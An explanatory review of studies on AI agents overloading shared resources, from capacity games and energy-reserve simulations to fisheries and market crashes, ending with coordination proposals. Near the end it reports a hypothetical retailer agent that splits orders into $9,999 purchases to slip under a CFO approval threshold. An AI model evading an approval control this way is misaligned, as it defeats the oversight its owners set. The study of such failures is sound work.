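When capacity was below about half the number of agents, coin flips caused the least overload, and learning and model diversity increased it. Above half, a mix of different models that learned almost never overloaded the resource. The effect of groups also depended on capacity. In a version with 15 agents, forming groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the number of agents and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

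With seven agents and a capacity of one, level 5 agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet those that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps or harms. On this view, a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars the same cheap software.

### Average demand that does not follow capacity

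The coin flips did well at low capacity partly because Johnson used the capacity to set their odds. With a capacity of two, each coin comes up "try" two times in seven, so average demand equals capacity. The language-model agents' demand was not matched to capacity in this way. A program used the capacity to interpret their forecasts, but the rule in step 3 kept their average demand near half the population.

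The seven agents start with values of p spread evenly from 0 to 1. If they all have the same forecast f, their average probability of trying is 0.5f + 0.5(1 − f), which is 0.5 for any f. When the forecast is for plenty of room, the agents that follow it try more often and the agents that do the opposite try less often. Average demand is therefore 3.5, whatever the capacity. The groups that form later usually keep this balance, with three agents at high values of p, three at low values and one in between. Johnson reports that average demand at level 5 stayed around three to four even when there was room for more.

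Seven fair coins also produce an average demand of 3.5, without any language models, learning or groups. The table shows how often they would overload the resource, compared with coins set to match the capacity.

| Capacity | Coins set to match capacity | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins do worse up to a capacity of three and better from four upwards, which is where Johnson's crossover lies. Their 94% at a capacity of one is also close to the 91.5% Johnson observed. The crossover is therefore weak evidence about sophistication, because any group whose demand stays near half its size would show it. The low overload rate at high capacity is not a clear success either, because an average demand of 3.5 with room for six leaves 2.5 units unused on average.

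The winning agents mostly didn't use the resource. With a capacity of one, it is overloaded whenever more than one agent uses it, and only 8.5% of rounds had no overload. A follower that won 84.2% of rounds must therefore have won at least 75.7% of all rounds by correctly holding back. An agent that always held back would have won even more often. Johnson describes this as individual success during collective failure, but agents score by correctly guessing what the others will do, and a car that wins by staying away is still uncharged.

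Johnson built the groups into the program, which gives each agent a loyalty score and moves it to a group with a similar p when that score falls too low. Johnson acknowledges that it is an open question whether real devices would form such groups through repeated interaction alone.

Another problem with the advice about charging stations is that the simple software works only if it knows there are seven cars and two stations. Even then, it overloads the stations in 32% of rounds. Cars that knew how many cars and stations there were, and could agree on an order, could take turns and never overload the stations.

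### Why similar choices make demand swing

Variation in demand from round to round matters as well as average demand. When agents choose independently, some request more than usual while others request less, so the differences largely cancel, but they add up if the agents choose alike.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the formula for this effect. If each of N agents requests one unit with probability q, and every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is

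Nq(1 − q) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

A correlation of 0 means two agents' choices are unrelated, and 1 means they are always the same. Suppose 100 agents share a capacity of 60 units, and each requests one unit in half of the rounds. Average demand is 50. If the agents choose independently, the standard deviation of demand is 5, and they overload the resource in about 2% of rounds. A correlation of only 0.1 between each pair of agents multiplies the variance by 10.9 and raises the standard deviation to 16.5. If demand still roughly follows a bell curve, overloads then occur in about a quarter of rounds.

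The same correlation among ten agents would multiply the variance by only 1.9. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950, and each pair adds a little to the variance. Weak correlation is therefore hard to detect in a small test but harmful in a large deployment. Correlation also matters in markets, where many trading agents may sell at once.

Dividing the agents into groups limits the swings. If seven agents all copy one coin flip, the variance is proportional to 7², or 49. If they split into groups of three, three and one, and each group copies its own independent flip, the variance is proportional to 3² + 3² + 1², or 19. Johnson uses this calculation to explain why groups reduced overload when capacity was low.

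Correlation between agents' requests can make swings in demand larger but overloads less frequent. If seven agents each flip their own fair coin to decide whether to request a resource with a capacity of one, they overload it in 94% of rounds. If all seven follow the same coin, they overload it in only 50% of rounds, but every overload involves seven requests. Correlation mainly makes overloads more frequent when average demand is below capacity and the resource would usually have room to spare.

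Identical language models can produce this kind of correlation even when they share a goal. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model ten steps to collect eight balls. At each step, both copies chose a ball at the same time without communicating, and if they chose the same one, neither got it. With output randomness turned off, they never completed the task, because after each collision both reasoned the same way and chose the same new ball. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the names did not determine which balls each copy should take.

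Randomness separates the copies only some of the time. If two agents choose from eight balls with the same probabilities, they pick the same ball at least one time in eight. They have at most a 27% chance of clearing all eight balls in the minimum of four steps. In tests with some randomness, copies using ordinary step-by-step reasoning succeeded within ten steps in 40.7% of trials, a figure that includes two similar tasks with other objects.

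When the instructions asked each copy to work out a division of the targets and take the part that matched its role, this rose to 99.3%. The copies' similarity then helped them, because they reasoned alike about the division. They had no conflict of interest and had the information they needed from the start, but the ordinary instructions did not lead them to use it.

Simultaneous requests have also caused failures in practical work. *HiveMind* (2026) describes an April 2026 run in which 11 Claude Code agents started writing test programs for security flaws at the same time. Three failed after connection errors, and the other eight finished because their requests happened to be far enough apart. The paper attributes the failures to poor coordination rather than insufficient capacity, and argues that all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart. This was a single run,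 but the failures occurred without competing owners.

### Commercial models that knew the capacity

Johnson's small models were not told the capacity. To test whether larger models do better when they are told, Mori and Johnson ran commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in groups of three or four with a capacity of one or two. The agents were told the capacity, the number of agents and the demand in recent rounds, but could not communicate. Scoring was the same as in Johnson's game. The 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds each and involved 154 agents in all.

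With four agents and a capacity of two, groups of larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Groups of smaller models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 53.8%. If each agent decided by coin flip, with the odds set so that average demand equaled capacity, the group would overload it in 31% of rounds.

Johnson cites the result as evidence that more capable models are worse at sharing a resource, but the result is hard to rely on because the runs also differed in the agents' instructions and in how much randomness the researchers added. Mori and Johnson say these differences may explain part of the gap.

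The 72.5% also appears to conflict with another of their figures. With a capacity of two, at least three of the four agents must make requests in every overloaded round, so the agents must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average (three-quarters of 72.5%). Yet 19 of the 20 large-model agents in the four-agent runs belonged to a cluster of 42 whose members contributed to an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. Even if the other 23 members never contributed to one, those 19 could average at most 46%. The two figures cannot both be right if they describe the same runs.

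The comparison with coin flips also needs care, because the scoring rewards agents for requesting when there is room and holding back when there isn't, not for avoiding overload itself. In the Nash equilibrium where four agents request equally often, each requests about 65% of the time, and together they overload a capacity of two in 57% of rounds. The smaller models' overload rate of 53.8% is therefore close to what self-interested agents who reason well would produce, and the incentives could explain most of the gap between these models and the coin flips.

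Incentives explain much less of what happened when Mori and Johnson gave every agent in a group the same personality. Each group had three large models sharing a capacity of one. In this game, the overload rate is 50% at equilibrium and 26% if the agents decide by tossing coins weighted so that average demand equals capacity.

| Instruction to all three agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Be cautious and avoid crowds | 25% |
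| Do the opposite of what most will do | 70% |
| Expect patterns to repeat | 81% |
| Be optimistic and expect room | 89% |

The high rates arose mainly because the agents in the worst groups made too many requests, not because their choices were correlated. Mori and Johnson found only weak correlation between the agents' choices in all four groups. Suppose three agents each independently make a request 80% of the time, and the system can serve only one request per round. They would overload it in about 90% of rounds.

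At that rate of requests, an agent would win 64% of the time by holding back and only 4% by requesting. The optimistic agents could see from recent rounds that the resource was nearly always full, and their own scores also favored holding back. They kept requesting anyway, apparently because they had been instructed to expect room. Across all the runs, three agents requested the resource in every round and never got it.

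An owner could easily write "be optimistic" or something similar without thinking about shared capacity. One sentence of instructions had a larger effect here than the reported effect of model size. Cautious instructions also have a drawback, because most of the agents that rarely made requests went unserved for long periods.

### Five services on one server

In other experiments, agents have good reason to take too much. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server that could supply 20 units of computing power per round. The agents handled images, text, video, code and voice, and each could request between 2 and 8 units. An agent's work improved with the computing power it received. If total requests exceeded 20, the server reduced each agent's share to

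request × (20 ÷ total requests)².

If all five agents request 4 units, each receives 4. If one of them then requests 8, that agent receives 5.6 and the others receive 2.8 each. Requesting 8 gives an agent the most computing power whatever the others request. But if all five request 8, each receives only 2, and half of the server's capacity goes unused.

The waste comes partly from the server's rule. If the server divided its 20 units in proportion to the requests, the agents would still have a reason to request 8 each, but each would receive 4. The rule in the experiment penalizes the whole group for an overload, but an individual agent can still profit by causing one.

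Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions over five rounds. One prioritized the agent's own work over avoiding overload, another reversed the order, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third sets led to less waste than the first, but none of the three eliminated overload. After every round, the agents received reports on the allocations and reductions, which showed that overloads were happening. Some still refused to lower their requests and left the others to cut back.

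An agent that prioritizes avoiding overload still has to decide how much to give up, because many combinations of requests add up to 20. The agents could not discuss this. Huang and colleagues conclude that changing the instructions helps but that such systems may need stronger coordination or hard limits.

### A reserve that carries past use forward

Overusing a battery, fishery or groundwater supply leaves less for later rounds, whereas a server begins each round with its full capacity even if agents overloaded it in the round before. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, simulated four households that share a renewable energy reserve. Each household has an agent instructed to keep that household's electricity supply going throughout the run.

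Every household generates 7.25 kWh by day and needs 10 kWh at night. It has its own battery and can switch off up to 3 kWh of its night-time demand. If the households make no cuts, they need 11 kWh a night between them from the shared reserve. Any shortfall comes from expensive grid power. The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts with 30. Each day it gains

r × S × (1 − S/60),

where S is the amount stored and r sets the speed of renewal. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full, and it shrinks as the reserve approaches empty or full. Heavy use also gradually reduces how much the reserve can hold.

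In the hardest of the four main conditions, the households need 11 kWh a night, 20% more than the reserve's largest possible gain of 9.17 kWh. If they drew the full amount every night, the reserve would fall by less than 2 kWh in the first round, and the lower level would slow the next renewal. By the ninth round the reserve would be falling by more than 6 kWh, and in the tenth it would be empty, even without any wear.

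A small cut at the start would prevent this. The households need to use 1.83 kWh less in total, or about 0.46 kWh each, and each can switch off 3 kWh. Delay makes recovery harder. If total use fell to 8 kWh a night, the reserve would recover only if it still held more than about 19 kWh. Below that level, it would continue to run down. The overloaded server had a similar threshold, since it could clear a short queue but not a long one.

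Each run used four copies of one model for 24 rounds, and each model had ten runs per condition. When renewal could match or exceed demand, the reserve stayed at or very near the level at which it renews fastest. When demand exceeded the maximum possible renewal, all three models ran the reserve down. The table gives the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the level of fastest renewal. A gap of 0 means the reserve never fell below that level, and 1 means it was always empty.

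| Model | Gap with demand 10% too high | Gap with demand 20% too high | Average round in which the reserve ran out (demand 20% too high) | Gap with more reasoning (demand 20% too high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.13 | 0.39 | 19.8 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.24 | 0.46 | 17.0 | 0.10 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 14.3 | 0.58 |

When demand was 20% too high, the reserve effectively ran out in 29 of 30 runs. GPT-5.4-mini's early requests exceeded the largest possible gain by only 4% on average, but its reserve still ran out in every run. This later cost the agents' own households money because they had to buy grid power, at least 93% of it in the second half of the run.

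Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether more reasoning would help, but not remedies such as communication or quotas. More reasoning greatly reduced depletion with Gemini but made no clear difference with the other two models, and even Gemini's reserve fell below the level at which it renews fastest. The researchers also made the reserve renew faster while raising demand to keep it 20% too high. All three models still depleted the reserve, so slow renewal was not the cause.

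### Selfishness, patience and missing information

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the agents with two calculated strategies. In one, a planner chose a single strategy that was best for all four households together, while in the other, each household chose what was best for itself. Both used a discount factor to give later rounds less weight. With a factor of 0.95, an outcome 14 rounds away counts for about half as much as the same outcome in the current round, and with 0.90, less than a quarter.

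With a factor of 0.95, both strategies preserved the reserve in all four main conditions. The selfish households cut back because they would need the reserve later. With a factor of 0.90, selfish households depleted it about as much as the language models did. Self-interest alone therefore did not make depletion inevitable, whereas on the shared server it was enough to cause waste.

The comparison does not show why the models behaved so impatiently. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that poor planning, a weak understanding of how the reserve renews, or failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. The calculated strategies come from a limited search among simple strategies, and they were calculated over a longer horizon than the 24 rounds the agents played.

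Missing information may have contributed. Each agent saw the current level of the reserve and the expected gain but had no record of earlier rounds, so it could not see that the level was falling. It also had no information about how much the others were drawing or how long the run would last. It was told that four households with the same role shared the reserve and that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity. From the expected gain of 9.17 kWh, it could have worked out that an equal share, about 2.3 kWh a night, was a sustainable starting point.

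### Better reasoning and sustainable harvests

GovSim, an earlier simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, also pointed to poor foresight. Its agents share a renewable resource such as a fishery. They choose their harvests at the same time and then discuss the situation freely, repeating this for up to 12 months or until the resource collapses (*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models Piatti and colleagues tested sustained the resource, mostly because the others could not reason about the long-term effects of their harvests. The larger closed models survived more often, according to *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026).

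But more capable models do not always share better. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a 2025 experiment in which agents could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish those that did not. Reasoning models avoided paying to punish and contributed less, which left them and the group worse off. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite another experiment in which capable models failed to cooperate even when they would have lost nothing by cooperating.

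The mixed results may be due to the games' different incentives. In a fishery, an agent that reasons well can see that overfishing will hurt it later. On the shared server, the same ability would lead a self-interested agent to request 8 units every time. Greater capability should therefore help most when enough of the future harm from an agent's actions falls on the agent itself.

Newer models still often fail in GovSim. Yuan and colleagues ran it with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, under altered rules that did not allow discussion. With ordinary reasoning, the groups lasted an average of just over three of the 12 rounds (26.5%). One method that had each agent predict what the others would do lowered this to two rounds, because agents that expected others to harvest had a reason to harvest first. Similarly, some of the chemical plants had remained unstable even when the controllers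 knew each other's plans.

The instructions that had helped the copies divide the balls raised the average to 85.2%, or about ten rounds. The model and the resource were the same, so the original failures were not due to a fixed limit on what the model could do. But the instructions also told each agent to work out how the team should divide a resource when one agent's use leaves less for the rest, so they may have changed what the agents were trying to achieve as well as how well they reasoned.

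### Discussion and voting

Communication is a natural remedy for agents that can't tell what the others intend. Agents could not communicate in the experiments with fixed capacity and with the energy reserve, so those experiments can't show whether it would have helped. GovSim's original agents could talk after every harvest, but this was not enough to keep most groups from failing. The failure rate alone doesn't show how much worse the groups would have done without discussion. Yuan and colleagues' results without discussion don't show this either, because the models and rules were different.

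*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies five agents that share a fishery. The agents choose how many fish to catch, discuss possible rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. Rules that pass take effect automatically and can penalize large catches, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group. In the hardest setting, the fishery cannot support all five agents.

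The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, and then voted those rules down. They voiced ethical concerns throughout. They evidently recognized what would save the fishery, so a lack of information or ideas doesn't fully explain the result. Extended reasoning helped somewhat, as did starting the group with a stock of shared resources.

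## Automated trading and wealth-management agents in one market

In a financial market, the limited resource is other investors' willingness to buy at the current price. Each sale uses up some of it, so the next seller has to accept a lower price. Many trading programs sell when prices fall, because their owners want to limit losses. If enough programs do this, their sales can turn a small fall into a large one.

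### From a fall in price to more sales

One such rule protects a minimum amount of wealth. Suppose an investor has $100, wants to keep at least $80 and holds shares worth three times the difference, or $60. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $54 and the investor's wealth is $94. The rule now allows only 3 × $14 = $42 of shares, so the investor sells $12. Selling is sensible for one investor because it leaves the remaining $94 less exposed to further falls. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, recounts that in October 1987 investors were managing $60–90 billion of shares with formulas of this kind, known as portfolio insurance, and sold as the market crashed.

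The effect on the market depends on how much the agents together sell for each 1% fall in price, and on the market's depth, meaning the amount of selling that lowers the price by 1%. Suppose ten agents each sell $5 million for every 1% fall, and the depth is $100 million. Bad news lowers the price by 1%. The agents sell $50 million, which lowers it by another 0.5%. They then sell $25 million, which lowers it by 0.25%. Each round of selling is half the size of the last, and the price falls by 2% in all.

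The ratio of selling to depth, here 0.5, is the gain of the loop, κ. If κ is below 1, as the small-gain condition requires,

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − κ).

| Agents | Depth | κ | Total fall after an initial 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | 0.5 | 2% |
| 16 | $100 million | 0.8 | 5% |
| 24 | $100 million | 1.2 | each round is larger than the last |
| 10 | $40 million | 1.25 | each round is larger than the last |

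Kohli calls 1/(1 − κ) the synchronized-liquidation multiplier. The loop stops fading once the agents control a critical share of the market, which in this example means 20 agents. Every agent follows the same rule in all four rows, so an owner who tested one agent alone would not find the problem. The last row has no more agents than the first, but buyers have withdrawn. A growing fall ends when the agents have nothing left to sell, low prices attract new buyers, or the exchange halts trading.

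### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares dropped by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered, as FOW reported in *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated together. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote their report at length. It gives this sequence:

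1. At 2:32 p.m., in an already volatile market, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion, and the group wanted to hedge shares it owned.
2. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
3. High-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the first sales. Some bought E-minis and at the same time sold shares or index funds, which carried the pressure into the stock market.
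4. By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' standing orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day.
5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilized and then began to recover.
6. Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Stop-loss orders, which sell once a price drops to a set level, met few buyers and lowered prices further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.
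7. By 3:08, most prices had recovered.

With the stop-loss orders, falling prices triggered sales that pushed prices down further. The selling program had a different weakness, because it ignored price and limited its sales to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. High volume usually means that a market can absorb large orders, but that afternoon high-frequency traders were rapidly reselling contracts to one another. If each contract the program sold changed hands 12 times within a minute, those trades alone would let it sell 12 × 9% = 108% as many contracts in the next minute. This example is hypothetical, but it shows how a volume-based limit can fail to slow a seller when buyers are disappearing.

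### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' report treated the large sale as the trigger. CME, which runs the exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. It considered the orders a legitimate hedge and said market sentiment had clearly worsened before they were placed.

A sale's share of trading volume can understate its effect, however, because the same contract counts every time it changes hands. Kirilenko and colleagues examined how many contracts the fast intermediaries were willing to hold and found that their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 over the four days studied. The program sold almost six times that number in 13 minutes, so most of the contracts had to go to other buyers, who wanted a much lower price.

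Many people blamed high-frequency traders instead. Slides for an early presentation of the research, also titled *The Flash Crash*, cite a June 2010 survey in which over 80% of US retail advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as main contributors. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between holdings and prices changed during the crash for the slower intermediaries they classify as market makers, but not for high-frequency traders.

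This is evidence that high-frequency traders didn't suddenly change their strategy. Their usual strategy may still have made the crash worse, because a rule that works with ordinary orders can do harm when a very large one arrives.

Researchers also disagree about how the program traded. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the program never submitted orders that would execute immediately at the available price, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its sell orders were of this kind. The quick recovery after a five-second pause suggests that the trading itself, rather than news about companies, caused most of the final drop.

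### A simulated market with wealth-management agents

Kohli asks what would happen if similar selling rules ran for millions of ordinary investors. In Kohli's "agentic wealth layer", clients talk to agents built on a few language models, and the agents choose investments, check risks and trade. Kohli simulates this market with 20 shares and cash. The shares' baseline returns, before any agent trades, come from blocks of real daily returns of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022.

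The simulated agents follow fixed rules and do not run language models. Each trading day has four steps:

1. Each agent forms a view of every share. The view combines an element common to all model providers, one specific to the agent's provider and one specific to the client, and it also extrapolates recent returns.
2. If the client talks to the agent that day, the agent updates its target portfolio. Clients talk to their agents more often after large market moves.
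3. Every agent checks its risk. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when measured volatility exceeds a target. Three in ten halve their holdings after a loss of more than 15% from the client's peak.
4. The agents trade immediately, and their combined orders move prices. Four times as much net selling lowers a price only about twice as far, and the imbalance fades by 5% a day.

The agents manage 5% of the market in the main version. This share is hypothetical, because large-scale data on such agents' trades do not yet exist. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% for help with portfolio decisions.

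Kohli measures the damage by the largest five-day falls that the agents cause. In the worst 1% of periods, the fall exceeded 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The market's overall volatility hardly changed, rising from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% with a 15% share, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the effect.

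Speed also made a difference. Kohli compared the agents with older automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The agents' worst falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the advisers', but these estimates are rough because each comes from three simulations.

### Millions of clients with about two independent views

Agents that use the same underlying model tend to interpret the same news alike. Models from different providers also agree to some extent, so using more providers removes only part of the correlation. Kohli calculates the average correlation between two clients' views as

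ρ = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H].

Here h is the share of the variation in views that comes from the individual client, c is the share of the remaining variation that all providers have in common, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. With h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66, the correlation is 0.49.

The average view of N clients then varies as much as the average of N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent investors. The same bracketed factor enlarged swings in demand in the capacity games. As N grows, this effective number of investors approaches 1/ρ, about 2.0 here. With a very large number of equally popular providers, H would approach zero, but the effective number would rise only to about 3.5.

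Some of these inputs are better supported than others. H comes from worldwide chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of usage, but people may use different providers for investment advice. The value of c comes from an earlier simulation of language-model traders by Ross and colleagues. Kohli cites no measurement for h, although the result depends heavily on h. If individual clients accounted for 80% of the variation instead of 40%, the effective number would be about six.

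### Why similar views did not cause larger market-wide falls

In Kohli's simulations, concentrating clients with fewer providers left fewer effective opinions in the market but did not increase market-wide falls. Agents acting on these opinions mostly sell one share and buy another, which can disrupt individual prices but involves little net selling across the whole market. But the risk rules make many agents reduce their holdings of all shares at the same time.

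When agents held strong views, the worst falls were slightly larger with independent views (2.05%) than with a single provider (1.44%). This comes from how sales affect prices in the model. Suppose the price effect of an imbalance is its square root. If two shares start in balance and agents sell one unit of each, both prices fall by 1. If earlier trading has left four units of excess buying in one share and four of excess selling in the other, the same sales lower the average price by only about 0.25. When Kohli made the price effect proportional to sales, the single provider's advantage was no longer distinguishable from zero. It would therefore be unwise to count on similar views to protect a real market.

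The concentration of clients did matter when only one provider's model went wrong. Kohli made agents too pessimistic for five days, as a corrupted news source might. The market fell by 1.05% when this affected a provider with 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. When the error affected every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how clients were distributed.

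These results partly conflict with *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* by Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the US Federal Reserve but present their own views. Using a mathematical model with illustrative numbers, they prove that adding agents cannot dilute the risk from an AI model that all the agents share, and they recommend limiting dependence on any single AI model in advance. Kohli's test with a faulty provider supports this advice for errors in one model. However, limiting dependence would not prevent sales triggered by risk rules that respond to the same falling prices, whichever model each agent uses.

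### How much the feedback itself contributed

The simulated agents sold at the same time, but the repeated rounds of selling seem to have added little to the price fall. Even when Kohli gave every agent a risk rule and made price effects proportional to sales, the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06, which enlarges an initial fall by about 6% under the multiplier formula. The estimate covers only reactions to the previous day's return, so it may miss slower feedback through measured volatility.

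Kohli found a similar result with an index built from the agents' total net trading, public returns and an estimate of how strongly trades move prices. The index explained 56% of the variation in later worst falls across simulated markets that Kohli had not used to fit it. Leaving out the loop gain made no difference, and provider concentration explained none of the variation.

The market's depth could change this. In one variant, trades moved prices by up to twice the usual amount in volatile periods, and the simulated markets remained stable. When Kohli raised the limit to three times, one of three markets collapsed, and the agents' effect on prices grew without bound. The main results therefore depend on buyers not withdrawing as sharply as they did in the flash crash.

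Kohli also replayed real market falls with the agents added. With a 10% share of the market, they deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, from about 40% to about 48%. In the 2008 replay, they made the final low slightly less deep because they sold early and bought back before the market reached it. These are simulations, and the replayed prices already include the effects of any automated selling at the time.

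### Changing how agents trade or what they think

Kohli tested two groups of remedies with the agents managing 5% of the market. One changed the automated risk rules and trades, and the other made the agents' opinions more diverse.

| Remedy | Change in worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| *Automated trading* | |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Vary the risk rules' settings between clients | −52% |
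| Cap the agents' daily trading after unusually heavy flows | −35% |
| All three together | −63% |
| *Opinions* | |
| Ten equal model providers | no clear change |
| Raise the client-specific share of views from 40% to 80% | +6% |
| Add strong random noise to each agent's views | +12% |

The three changes to trading also work well together. The cap limited trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two changes, because they had already spread out the sales. Across 14 variants of the model, the combination reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70%, but its effect on clients' risk-adjusted returns was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

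The best remedy depends on the risk rule. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the agents' settings reduced the worst falls by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. Slower trading helped less because all the agents still measured the same rise in volatility. When every agent instead halved its holdings after a large loss, slower trading reduced the worst falls by 34%. Varying the settings had no clear effect because clients already reached that loss at different times, as some held more shares than others.

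More varied opinions might still help stabilize the prices of individual shares. Among agents with strong views, making a larger part of those views client-specific reduced the largest relative price moves between shares by 15%. Kohli also recommends model diversity for this purpose, but in the simulations, switching to ten equal providers had no clear effect on these moves.

The model leaves out investors who might buy when the agents push prices too low, or sell first because they expect the agents to follow. It also covers only large US shares, which are easier to sell than many other assets. The percentages are therefore better evidence about which remedies address synchronized selling than about the size of its effects in a real market.

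### What central banks have found so far

Central banks have warned about correlated trading by AI agents but have not reported a market crash caused by it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) says that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

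Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the committee still considered the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions limited. The committee warned that agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each agent worked as intended. In a survey that the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. In response to another question, 46% said they had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are percentages of firms, not of the money their agents control, so they can't be used as the market share that Kohli had to assume.

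The Bank is also working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. The BIS's *Project Logos* poster says the project will compare these agents with rule-based ones, identify what makes their behaviour correlated and examine whether they amplify stress. This would test the assumption that language-model agents trade much like rule-based ones, which Kohli's simulation could not test.

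## Proposals for coordinating AI agents on shared infrastructure

An exchange can halt trading when prices fall too fast, and a grid operator can disconnect a power plant, but AI agents with different owners may share systems where nobody has such powers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines which controls are available and who could apply them. Its framework, funded by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations join a platform or agreement with common rules, or agents interact on the open internet, where no one sets rules for all of them.

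The framework offers a range of controls but prescribes none, and few deployed systems exist to test them on. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected their agents to one another.

### Two agents with one owner

Even a single owner can fail to coordinate its agents. In an earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical retailer with two language-model agents. One keeps products in stock, and the other minimizes the cash tied up in unsold goods. Their dispute unfolds as follows:

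1. A product occasionally sells out, so the inventory agent starts ordering enough to hold three months of spare stock.
2. The cash-flow agent delays the orders.
3. The inventory agent marks every order as critical.
4. The cash-flow agent requires the chief financial officer to approve any order above $10,000.
5. The inventory agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999.

The retailer loses its bulk discounts and sometimes has shortages and sometimes surplus stock, even though both agents meet their targets. It could give both agents a common objective, such as profit, or limit total spending instead of the size of each order. If the agents had separate owners, the owners would have to agree on an objective or accept a limit that someone else sets.

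### Who could coordinate separate owners

Four parties could take on this role, and they differ in what they can observe and enforce.

| Coordinator | What it can observe | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator | Total use, and the requests from each account | Quotas, prices, delays and disconnection on its own system |
| Deployers acting jointly | Their own agents' instructions and logs, and whatever the others agree to share | Contract terms, such as usage limits and joint tests |
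| Model developer | Use of the models it hosts, across many owners | Training, the timing of updates, and limits on its own platform |
| Regulator | Whatever the law entitles it to demand | Legal duties and penalties, within its jurisdiction |

The operator is best placed to prevent overload, because every request has to pass through its system. It can refuse a request within milliseconds without knowing why the agent made it. But it can't tell which requests matter most to their owners, and it has no power over other systems that the same agents use.

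Deployers know what they have instructed their agents to do, but an agreement among them binds only those who join. A model developer can influence agents whose owners have never dealt with one another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) suggest releasing model updates gradually and monitoring agents for correlated behaviour. If a developer updates a tenth of its users at a time, it may notice a new tendency to overuse some resource before all the agents have it. This works only for models that the developer hosts, since it cannot observe or update copies that others have downloaded.

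Developers already impose some limits on agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) notes that Anthropic's platform for managed agents caps how many can run at once in a session. This protects a shared system from one customer's agents, but the agents of a thousand customers could still overload it together.

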